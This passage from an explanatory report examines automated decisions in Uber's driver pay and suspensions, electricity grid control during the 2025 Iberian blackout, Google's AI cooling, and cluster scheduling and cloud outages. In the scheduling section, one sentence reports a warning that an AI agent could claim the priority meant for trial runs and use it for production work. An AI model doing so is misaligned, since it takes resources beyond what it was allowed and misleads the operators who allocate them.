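Binns and colleagues also tested whether pay had become harder to predict. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well (0.84), but one trained on 2022 data failed completely for 2023 (−54). A year later the score was back at 0.89, so the new system had patterns that a model, and perhaps an experienced driver, could learn. The new prices may not explain the full drop, since a model trained on 2017 data predicted 2023 pay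 fairly well (0.79), which suggests that some of the failures came from unstable models.

Uber disputed the study, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). In response to earlier press reports that it had kept as much as 47 percent of a fare, the company had said that such figures did not hold when averaged over a week, and that its share had been stable for years. The study's mean supports the claim that the share was stable. The study also covers only 258 of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who request their data may have had more problems than most.

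WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons in a Dutch lawsuit, describes a claim on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries. Economists working for the claimants estimated that 66.7 percent of the British drivers in their data had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data the share was 48 percent. These are preliminary figures that one side in the lawsuit paid for, but even they don't suggest that automated pay leaves every driver worse off.

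It is also difficult to decide what counts as better performance. Everyone involved in a crash would rather have avoided it, but a pound cut from a driver's pay goes to Uber or to a passenger. A pricing system can therefore work exactly as the company intended and still be bad for drivers.

### Suspension and the "symbolic" reviewer

A driver whom Uber suspends loses all income from the platform at once. Four drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, three of them had received messages with no details of what they had supposedly done. Uber told all four that the decision was final.

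The central issue in the case was a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. According to the account of the first hearing in WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and two employees on its risk team then had to agree before the company closed an account.

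In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the work of its reviewers in Kraków, Poland, to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples of the team basing a final decision on a conversation with a driver it had temporarily blocked. Three of the four drivers won access to information about the decisions, but the fourth, whose message from Uber had described the behaviour at issue, did not. In a companion case, which WageIndicator also summarised, drivers sought information about how Uber matches them with passengers, sets prices and calculates average ratings.

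The Amsterdam court did not count a signature without a real review as a person's decision. Its test is stricter than the formal one used for the pumping station, where even unread approval counted. The stricter test is better at catching oversight that exists only on paper, but it is harder to apply because someone has to find out what the reviewers did.

Uber was slow to provide the information even after the court rejected its argument that explaining the decisions would reveal trade secrets. In October 2023 the court found that the company had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

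A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The authority also found that computers had permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings.

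Uber said it would appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivation, and that drivers could dispute its decisions. It called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and other reasons, including suspected fraud. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber says it *no longer* removes drivers permanently by automated systems alone, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did. The regulator hasn't published the total number of drivers affected.

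### How each kind of error comes to light

Regulators dealt with Waymo's problem with construction zones far faster than with the drivers' complaint that led to the Dutch fine. California's regulator acted six days after three cars drove into the construction closure, though this slightly understates the response time because the problem went back at least to May. The Dutch fine came about six years after the complaint. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, traces the case to 2020, when a human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

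One reason is that other people can see what a car does. Construction workers, police officers and passing drivers were on the freeways, and someone filmed the second incident. When software suspends a driver, he may be the only person outside Uber who knows. He can't tell whether the same thing has happened to others, and he may not know what he is supposed to have done. Uber knows how many drivers it has suspended, but unless somebody reviews the cases properly, it doesn't know how many were suspended wrongly.

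The law is the other reason that driving is more visible than suspension. Waymo must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, which makes its safety comparison possible. Human drivers' crashes are much less visible, so Waymo's figures include a correction for unreported injuries. A crash count would still have missed the construction zone incidents, because nobody was hit. Governments could change these reporting rules. The Platform Work Directive, a newer European law, deals specifically with the automated management of platform workers.

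Wrongful suspensions would be harder to count than crashes, because some of the suspended drivers really did cheat. Successful appeals give only a minimum number of mistakes. If a platform suspends 1,000 drivers, 50 appeal and 40 win, at least 4 percent of the suspensions were wrong. The true figure could be far higher, since drivers who don't know what they are accused of have little to base an appeal on. An independent reviewer could get a fairer estimate by taking 100 suspensions at random, looking at the evidence and talking to the drivers.

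## Electricity grids: automatic control and the scheduling of power plants

A fault on an electricity grid can spread across a whole country in seconds, so grid operators make as many decisions as they can in advance and leave equipment to carry them out. They have worked this way for decades, which makes grids a good example of how rapid automatic control depends on decisions made more slowly beforehand.

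### From milliseconds to years

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. If customers use more than the plants produce, the spinning generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its target, which in Europe is 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

The fastest equipment is the *protection relay*, which disconnects a line, transformer or power plant within a fraction of a second when the current or voltage passes a limit. Each large generator also has a *governor*, a control loop that opens the turbine's valve as the generator slows. With a typical setting, a 2.5 Hz fall in frequency would take a plant from zero to full output, so a 0.1 Hz fall draws an extra 4 megawatts (MW) from a 100 MW plant with spare capacity. Governors stop the fall in frequency, but they don't bring it back to 50 Hz.

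A central computer does that over the next few minutes. Every few seconds, *automatic generation control* works out an "area control error" for each operator's part of the grid. In the North American version, leaving out a correction for meter errors, it is

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number that describes how strongly the area's power output and demand respond to frequency, in MW per 0.1 Hz. Suppose B is −50 and the area loses a 30 MW plant. Its exports fall from the scheduled 500 MW to 480 MW, and the frequency drops from 50 Hz to 49.98 Hz. The error is −20 − 10, or −30, so the computer raises output by 30 MW to replace the lost plant. Exports fell by only 20 MW because the response to the lower frequency had already made up the other 10.

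If the plant fails in a neighbouring area instead, the same response raises exports to 510 MW. The error is then 10 − 10 = 0, so the computer makes no correction and the neighbouring area has to make up the shortfall. The formula therefore also divides responsibility between companies, and people had to agree on that division before a computer could apply it.

Two slower calculations are used to schedule power plants. *Economic dispatch*, often run every five minutes, finds the cheapest combination of outputs from the running plants that meets demand without overloading the lines. *Unit commitment*, usually run a day ahead, selects which plants will run, since some need hours to start and can't operate below a minimum output. Both calculations work within decisions that last for years, such as how much spare capacity to require and which lines to build.

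Relays, governors and automatic generation control do engineering tasks, while setting a reserve standard is a managerial decision. Dispatch and commitment fall in between, because software turns prices and limits into a schedule that plant crews have to work under.

### What a reserve rule costs

Take a small grid with a constant demand of 120 MW and three plants:

| Plant | Output | Cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) |
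|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 100 MW | €20 |
| B | Up to 100 MW | €50 |
| C | 20 to 60 MW | €80 |

B can start or raise its output almost at once, but C needs three hours to start. The cheapest schedule runs A at 100 MW and B at 20 MW, which costs €2,000 + €1,000 = €3,000 an hour. If A fails, B can supply only 100 MW, and customers using the other 20 MW lose power until C is running. Losing B would have the same effect, because A is already at full output.

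Many grid operators follow a rule called N-1, under which the loss of any single plant or line must not cut anyone off. In this example, that means running C at its minimum of 20 MW, with A at 100 MW and B on standby. This costs €2,000 + €1,600 = €3,600 an hour. If A fails, B and C together can supply the 120 MW.

Software solves either problem instantly, but it doesn't determine whether the rule is worth €600 an hour. If a plant fails once a year, the rule costs about €5.3 million a year to prevent one three-hour cut of 20 MW, or 60 MWh. That is nearly €88,000 per MWh, several hundred times what a household might pay for it. If a plant fails every month, the figure drops to about €7,300. A utility could add a value for lost electricity to the formula, but somebody would still have to choose that value and take responsibility for it, as with the town's delayed repair.

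There may also be a cheaper option. If a factory agreed to switch off 20 MW on request for €300 an hour, the operator could keep the cheap schedule without cutting anyone off against their will. The software can't include this option unless someone has negotiated it with the factory.

### Voltage, the other thing to hold

The example deals only with the amount of power. Operators must also control voltage, which varies from place to place and depends largely on *reactive power*, the energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Long lines that carry little power also produce it.

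In April 2025 Spain's grid absorbed reactive power mainly in three ways. Large conventional plants (nuclear, gas and coal) could adjust their absorption as the voltage changed. Solar and wind farms absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Control-room staff could also manually connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

A gas plant may therefore have to run for its effect on voltage even when nobody needs its electricity. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, checks the market's schedule each day and pays extra plants to run where the grid needs them.

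### 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, carried out the official European investigation. Its leaders were from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one member from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator. The panel published its final report in March 2026 and assigned no liability.

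The sequence below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the 472-page report:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and reconnected lines. That calmed the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.
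2. From 12:32, large solar and wind farms reduced their output by about 500 MW. Their absorption of reactive power fell in proportion, and the voltage rose further.
3. At 12:32:57, a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation.
4. Between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18, relays disconnected another 1,655 MW. Each lost plant had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and set off more relays.
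5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The last link to France went at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada transformer.

Most of the automatic equipment did what people had set it up to do:

| What happened | Automatic or manual | What people had decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Relays disconnected power plants | Automatic | The voltage at which each relay would act, sometimes lower than the rules allowed |
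| Solar and wind farms absorbed less reactive power as their output fell | Automatic | The rule that tied absorption to output |
| Emergency schemes cut off customers | Automatic | To design the schemes for low frequency, not high voltage |
| Some shunt reactors stayed disconnected | Manual | To leave the switching to control-room staff |
| Nine plants were available for voltage control, not ten | Human decision, as far as anyone has shown | Not to replace a plant that dropped out the night before |

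The emergency schemes worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They cut off customers when the frequency falls, which helps if there is too little generation. But EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) points out that cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can push a high voltage higher. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities that own power plants, paid for the review by EPRI, an American electricity research institute.

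The manual switching of the reactors is the clearest case of too little engineering automation. At 12:32, about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Staff had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down, and had no time to reconnect it. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. The panel recommended automatic switching, which EPRI calls effective but not widely used in Spain.

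Automatic relays drove the collapse, so not every kind of additional automation would have helped. A relay protects the equipment behind it, while a reactor controller would have protected the voltage of the shared grid. Nobody had made sure that these two goals were compatible. Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts (kV), compared with 420 kV in most of Europe, but some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. A controller could therefore have kept the voltage within its legal limit and still left those plants no margin.

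Market rules made the problem worse. EPRI notes that Spain's trading intervals had shortened from an hour to 15 minutes, and that some solar and wind farms cut their output quickly when the price went negative. Such sudden changes are mainly a problem of balancing supply and demand where the farms regulate voltage, but in Spain they also changed the voltage. The trading rule and the farms' control setting seem to have acted together to cause this, although nobody has measured how much each contributed.

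### The tenth plant

The day before the blackout, Red Eléctrica calculated which conventional plants it needed for voltage control and scheduled ten, three nuclear and seven gas-fired, according to Strategic Energy. That evening, one of the only two plants chosen for the south-west, where the cascade later began, reported a fault. Red Eléctrica didn't replace it, and Spain began 28 April with fewer such plants than on any earlier day that year.

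After the second swing, Red Eléctrica asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start, but a cold plant of that kind needs about an hour and a half to come online. The plant was due at 14:00, and the grid collapsed at 12:33. An operator who wants another plant running at noon has to decide by mid-morning, and preferably the day before.

It is not clear how Red Eléctrica decided to go ahead with nine plants. EPRI found no details of the process in the official reports it reviewed, which were published up to October 2025. Simulation software is normally part of day-ahead planning, but nothing published suggests that a program made this choice on its own. The blackout is therefore evidence about how automatic equipment behaves under decisions people made, and it can't show whether a machine would have scheduled the plants better or worse.

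### Two accounts of the same shortage

Red Eléctrica maintains that it scheduled enough power plants. It explained in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that it makes its calculations "always assuming that all groups comply with the obligations" in the rules ("groups" are generating units). Several conventional plants then absorbed less reactive power than required, and others disconnected while the grid's voltage was still within limits. Concha Sánchez, the company's operations chief, told reporters that there would have been no blackout "had conventional power plants done their job in controlling the voltage" (Power Technology). Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) cited simulations by panel members from outside the company, which showed that the grid would have survived if the plants that fell short had absorbed more reactive power.

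The generating companies blame the scheduling. Marina Serrano, president of their association, AELEC, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that other plants in the south had been available to replace the missing one and that Red Eléctrica chose not to call them (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). She also argued that the danger was already known, since disconnections caused by high voltage had multiplied by 4.5 between 2021 and 2023. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, high voltage had disconnected several installations, and some of these were among the first to disconnect on the 28th. She said that only the operator could have acted on those signs, because only the operator can see the whole grid.

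Both accounts can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the grid needs plants to absorb 900 units of reactive power and that each plant should absorb 100. Nine plants are enough if they all comply. If three absorb only 70 each, the total is 810 and the voltage rises. Full compliance would have prevented the shortage, but so would a tenth plant, bringing the total to 910. The simulations that Red Eléctrica cites show that more absorption would have kept the grid running, but not who should have provided it.

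Deciding how much non-compliance to plan for is similar to deciding whether to pay €600 an hour in case a plant fails. Judging by its own description, Red Eléctrica planned for none. That assumption is hard to defend. The panel found that several large plants met their reactive power target less than 75 percent of the time, and that missing it had no financial consequence under Spanish rules. Operators also couldn't see in real time the gap between the reactive power they needed and what plants were supplying, pv magazine reported from the final report. However, the rules did oblige the plants to comply, and an operator that pays for spare plants because others might break the rules passes the cost to customers.

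The Spanish government's committee criticised both sides. La Moncloa published its report in June 2025, but only one of the 67 companies and other bodies consulted gave permission to publish its data. According to Balkan Green Energy News, the committee found that Red Eléctrica had not replaced the tenth plant in time, and that some plants had produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it. Argus Media's *TSO error, generation loss led to blackout* (2025) reports that Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible, spoke of programming mistakes by the operator and "improper" disconnections by the utilities. Red Eléctrica's later statement that the official reports prove it "did not fail" therefore goes too far. The European panel did not assign blame, but that does not clear anyone.

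### Paying for caution and answering for the lack of it

After the blackout, Red Eléctrica scheduled many more gas plants. Adjusting the schedule to the grid's technical needs cost €386.5 million in part of May 2025 alone, more than twice the figure for May 2024, according to S&P Global. This is the same kind of cost as the €600 an hour in the small example, but on a national scale, although the extra plants protected against high voltage as well as the loss of a plant.

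The Spanish energy regulator, CNMC, has since objected to the expense. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reported in November that CNMC had cut the company's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 percent, citing its heavy use of gas to stabilise the grid and errors in its forecasts. CNMC is also pursuing Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" offence that it identified while investigating the blackout. The two positions are compatible, because a good operator might have kept the grid safe with fewer gas plants. But the people who schedule the plants now risk a penalty for either too little caution or too much, and there is no agreed level for them to aim for.

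Determining responsibility for the blackout is taking far longer than establishing what physically happened. The panel published its detailed sequence of events in just over five months. CNMC opened its cases in April 2026, and each can take nine to eighteen months. CNMC (2026) stressed that the conduct under investigation does not in itself make a company the cause of the blackout, and some of it happened on other days. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* reported 56 cases at one point, three of them for very serious offences, against Red Eléctrica and two nuclear plant operators. On 3 December 2026, Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported the first proposed fines, for minor offences with a maximum of €600,000. According to Qué!, CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving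 Red Eléctrica's until last.

Part of the difference is in the records. Instruments logged much of the collapse to the second, but no log shows why nobody replaced the tenth plant. A scheduling program would probably have left a record, as with the town's repairs. Whether it would have booked a substitute depends on its rule. If the rule was based on Red Eléctrica's assumption that every plant would comply, the program might also have accepted nine plants.

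### What control rooms leave to machines

The repairs under way in Spain are mostly ordinary engineering automation. Under a new service, plants adjust their reactive power to follow voltage setpoints from Red Eléctrica. By April 2026, plants with 12.5 gigawatts of capacity were taking part, including 4.5 gigawatts from renewables, waste and plants that produce both heat and power. A lower voltage limit, which the European panel also recommended, is a managerial decision and requires no new equipment.

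Control rooms commonly use decision-support software for choices that staff make during the day. Every five or ten minutes, or on request, the software simulates the loss of each important line or plant and warns of trouble. EPRI points out that when staff switch equipment quickly, these warnings can lag behind and describe the grid as it was before the changes. EPRI also found no public account of which tools the Spanish control room had on 28 April or how well they worked.

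Grid operators have mostly used newer AI for paperwork. In 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, planned to pilot generative AI for reading equipment outage reports, which engineers had been reading themselves. People still do the switching in such an arrangement, in line with CISA's advice on active control. However, an engineer could still make a bad decision if the AI's summary leaves out an important outage.

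Whether a person or a machine makes a decision in a control room depends more on the time available than on how serious the decision is. In Spain, people were still connecting reactors by hand, while relays could cut off whole districts automatically. People had chosen beforehand which districts would be cut off first, but such choices can go out of date. At midday, a neighbourhood with many solar roofs may be supplying the grid, so cutting it off removes generation the grid needs. The panel recommended emergency schemes that check which way power is flowing before they disconnect anyone.

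## Data centres: cooling control and the automated allocation of computers

A data centre is a building full of computers that run programs for many users at once. Keeping the computers cool is an engineering task, while deciding how many computers each user gets is a managerial decision. Software now does a large part of both. Machines took over tasks on the electricity grid that people were too slow to do, but operators at Google's data centres had time to adjust the cooling themselves. A machine took over the cooling mainly because the work took too much effort.

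### Cooling: from recommendations to direct control

Chillers, pumps and cooling towers remove heat from the computers. Each has its own control loops, whose setpoints, such as how cold to make the water, usually come from fixed rules. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended better settings. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how different settings would affect the site's energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could rule out settings that would break the site's limits.

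In a test at one working data centre, energy use for cooling fell by 40 percent. The site's overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, fell by 15 percent. Total energy use probably fell by much less. If a site uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units used by its computers, a 15 percent cut in overhead lowers the total from 112 units to 110.2, or by 1.6 percent.

This was decision support, and operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the company was letting the AI act directly at several sites. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a cycle that repeats every five minutes, with safety checks along the way:

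1. The AI, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible actions.
2. It discards actions if it has little confidence in them or if they would break limits that the operators have set.
3. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.
4. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the site then goes back to its conventional rules.

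People still made the managerial decision about how much risk to accept. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range at first, which limited the savings. The savings grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. The 40 percent saving from the earlier recommendations was measured differently, so the two figures do not show that direct control worked less well. The 40 percent came from switching the recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30 percent came from a comparison with the period before AI control and could include the effects of other changes, such as new equipment.

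*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a more careful test of a similar system, though not in data centres. The test took place on a university campus and in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the conventional rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the complex. It saved less when hot weather and high demand pushed the equipment close to its maximum.

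Much of the difficulty lay in specifying the limits, because automating this engineering task meant that people had to spell out managerial decisions they used to make case by case. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit precisely. The final list had 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on their results. Some combinations left the AI with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the conventional rules broke them too. The researchers and managers then had to work out which limits were necessary.

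There is little public evidence about what Google uses now. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described AI cooling as running across all of Google's data centres, but it applied the 2016 results from one site to the whole fleet. It also misreported the 15 percent cut in overhead as a 15 percent improvement in the ratio of total energy to the computers' energy. By that figure, the hypothetical site above would use 95 units in total while its computers alone used 100, which is impossible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work of Luo and colleagues as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also doesn't list Google's own cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the results of its actions. Whether software still adjusts the cooling without a person's approval matters more here than the name of the method,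 and the main public account of that is still the one from 2018.

### Who gets a machine

A *cluster scheduler* is a program that assigns work to a large group of computers. Google's is called Borg. In a scheduler of this kind, a piece of work, or job, typically goes through four steps:

1. A team submits the job and states how much processor capacity and memory it needs. The job also has a *priority*, which ranks it against other jobs.
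2. The system checks the request against the team's *quota*, the amount of computing that the team may use.
3. The scheduler scores the available machines and picks one, as *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) describes for Borg.
4. While the job runs, Borg monitors what it uses and lends the rest to jobs with lower priority. If the first job needs those resources back, Borg stops the borrowers, according to *A Reference Architecture for Datacenter Scheduling* (2018).

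Lending out unused computing resources is worthwhile because users overestimate their needs in more than 90 percent of cases and sometimes waste up to 98 percent of what they requested, according to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers*.

Suppose a search service reserves 80 machines but uses only 50 at night. The scheduler lends the other 30 to a research team and takes them back in the morning, and the researchers lose some unfinished work. Finding spare machines is close to an engineering task, because the goal is to waste as little as possible. Ranking search above research is a managerial decision. People make it once, through priorities and quotas, and the scheduler then applies it to every job.

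This only works if the jobs are labelled accurately. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) warns that an AI agent could request the priority meant for trial runs and use it for full production work.

AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has improved the third step. Its language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the system uses the best ones to generate further proposals. For Borg it produced a short rule for scoring machines:

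score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The score is highest when both shares are small and roughly equal. This helps avoid stranded resources, such as free memory on a machine whose processors are all busy.

For example, machines X and Y each have four free processor cores, but X has 16 gigabytes (GB) of free memory and Y has 64 GB. A job that needs two cores and 8 GB scores −3 on X and about −4.9 on Y, so it goes to X. Y then has room for two memory-heavy jobs that need two cores and 32 GB each. If the small job had gone to Y, only one of the heavy jobs would have fitted there, and 24 GB would have been left unused because Y had no free cores.

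Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of the company's infrastructure but gave no newer figure for the scheduler.

The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity but wouldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. It doesn't change anyone's priority or quota. An AI wrote the rule, but it is ordinary code that engineers can read, and people decided to use it.

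### Maintenance software that stopped the network's controllers

On 2 June 2019 Google began maintenance at one of its sites. Software lists the jobs that maintenance will affect and either moves or stops them. This time it stopped the jobs that controlled Google's network, at several sites at once. Google Cloud (2019) traced this to two wrong settings that allowed this type of maintenance to stop the network-control jobs, and a bug that allowed a single maintenance event to affect groups of machines in different places.

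The program automated a managerial decision, because it took machines away from jobs without anyone's approval. It followed labels that had seemed harmless before the bug made them dangerous, and it did not compare the value of the maintenance with that of a working network.

Google had designed the network to run for a while without its controllers, and it did so for a few minutes. Then routes between some of the sites shut down, and traffic overloaded the remaining routes. Customers' machines in four cloud regions, around northern Virginia, Los Angeles, Montreal and São Paulo, became unreachable. Several other regions in the Americas lost part of their traffic, while those in Europe and Asia had no congestion of their own.

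Google's engineers received an alert within two minutes. Finding the cause took much longer, because their diagnostic tools competed for bandwidth on the same congested network and some engineers had to travel to secure facilities. They then halted the maintenance software, but the jobs it had stopped did not restart. The configuration data for those jobs was gone, so staff had to rebuild and redistribute it.

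### A quota policy with blank fields

Google uses a program called Service Control to check each request to its cloud services for permission and quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full report on how those checks failed. On 29 May 2025 Google added code for a new quota check. Part of the code was faulty, but that part never ran during the region-by-region rollout because no policy yet required it.

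On 12 June a new policy did require it, and the policy contained blank fields. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it tried to use the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

A quota limits what customers can use, and Service Control enforces it without a person deciding on each request. So this was also a failure of managerial automation, although it happened because the software couldn't handle the blanks, not because the quota was too strict or too generous. It is unclear whether a person or a program wrote the policy. Google Workspace's shorter notice, *Incident affecting AppSheet, Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Chat, Google Cloud Search* (2025), attributed the incident to an "invalid automated quota update", while the full report mentioned that Google froze "manual policy pushes" afterwards.

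Virtual machines that customers were already using kept running, but new requests failed across dozens of products, including Gmail and Google Drive. Recovery began fairly quickly because the developers had built in a "red button" to switch off the new check, and engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. Switching off the check worked because Google could process requests without it, whereas in 2019 the network couldn't run for long without the jobs that the software had stopped.

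One large region, us-central1, took longer to recover because many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the load elsewhere. Google's public status page had also failed, and customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

### Two address updates in the wrong order

The third outage began just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025 (20 October in Virginia, where the machines were). It started with DynamoDB, an Amazon database service that many other services rely on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of working machines.

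Amazon Web Services (AWS) automates this because DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. A program called the Planner regularly writes new plans for sharing traffic among the machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

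1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began to delete old plans. At the same time, the first one finally applied its plan, which was now far out of date, to DynamoDB's main address.
4. The second Enactor deleted that plan because it was old, even though it was now in use. The main address had no working machines behind it, and the automation could not repair the record.

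The failure was in engineering automation, since the programs only had to keep the addresses pointing at working machines, but it soon also disrupted the allocation of computers. AWS rents out virtual machines, and the system that starts them needs DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system gradually lost its claims on those servers, and it treats a server without a claim as unavailable.

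Engineers repaired the addresses by hand in about two and a half hours. The system then tried to renew its claims on so many servers at once that the claims expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts at a fix, engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks removed working machines from service because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, and engineers had to turn that removal off.

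Most of the disruption was in AWS's Northern Virginia region. However, some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift checked their user accounts through Virginia. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### Does allocation software fail more widely?

Software for allocation and policy would plausibly fail more widely than software for engineering tasks, because a quota often has to apply everywhere at once. Otherwise, a customer could get around it by spreading requests over several regions. A chiller controller only has to reach its own chillers and pumps.

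In July 2026, a voltage drop lasting three milliseconds knocked a chiller controller offline at a data centre in the Netherlands, according to Google Cloud (2026). The controller didn't signal the water pumps to restart, and the backup was unavailable because of construction work. One data hall reached 44°C. Staff restored the cooling by switching the pumps from "auto" to "hand". The failure affected 20 customers of one service, nine of another and six storage clusters.

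The three larger outages fit it less well:

| | Maintenance software, June 2019 | Quota policy, June 2025 | Address updates, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of automation | Managerial | Managerial | Engineering |
| How far it spread | Four regions cut off, several others impaired | Worldwide | One region, with some effects in all regions |
| How fast | Two to four minutes | Seconds | At once |
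| Time to find the cause | 1 hour 16 minutes | Within 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time until most services recovered | 4 hours 25 minutes | 3 hours | 14 hours 32 minutes |

The quota policy spread furthest, as the claim predicts, but the engineering failure took effect at least as fast and lasted longest. Two other engineering failures in 2019 suggest a different explanation for how far a failure spreads. On 22 October, Google's network-control software failed in a single zone, and about 20 percent of the virtual machines there lost their connections (Google Cloud, 2019). Nine days later, a failure involving network-control software with worldwide components disrupted requests to at least eight services for about four hours in total (Google Cloud, 2019). The second failure spread further because more systems depended on the same software.

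A widespread failure can happen without an automated decision. In 2017 an AWS employee mistyped part of a command and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017).

How widely a failure spreads therefore seems to depend mostly on how many systems share a component and how quickly a change reaches them. The companies' remedies reflect this. Google said it would stop its maintenance software from shutting down jobs in several locations at once, and would distribute policy data gradually to leave time to catch errors. AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, could remove when health checks fail. These limits would help with either kind of automation.

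The type of decision could still matter indirectly. In 2025 Google introduced the new code region by region but let the policy reach every region in seconds. Engineers see new code as risky but may see a new quota as a routine database entry. If companies generally take less care with policies than with code, policy failures will tend to spread further, even though a slower rollout could prevent that.

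Public reports can't show how common this is. AWS commits to publishing a report only when a failure is broad or severe, so narrow failures are mostly missing. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineering failures, 10 of which spread widely, and 50 policy failures, 5 of which do. The published reports would show twice as many widespread engineering failures as policy ones, even though a policy failure was ten times as likely to spread.

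The reports also cover only crashes, and none of the three outages involved poor judgement, such as a program giving machines to the wrong team. If a company set every research team's quota 10 percent too low, the mistake would spread as widely as the blank policy did, but it would not set off an alarm, just as no alarm would sound if the town's fire reserve were too small.

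## AI agents: doing the work, running a shop and choosing research

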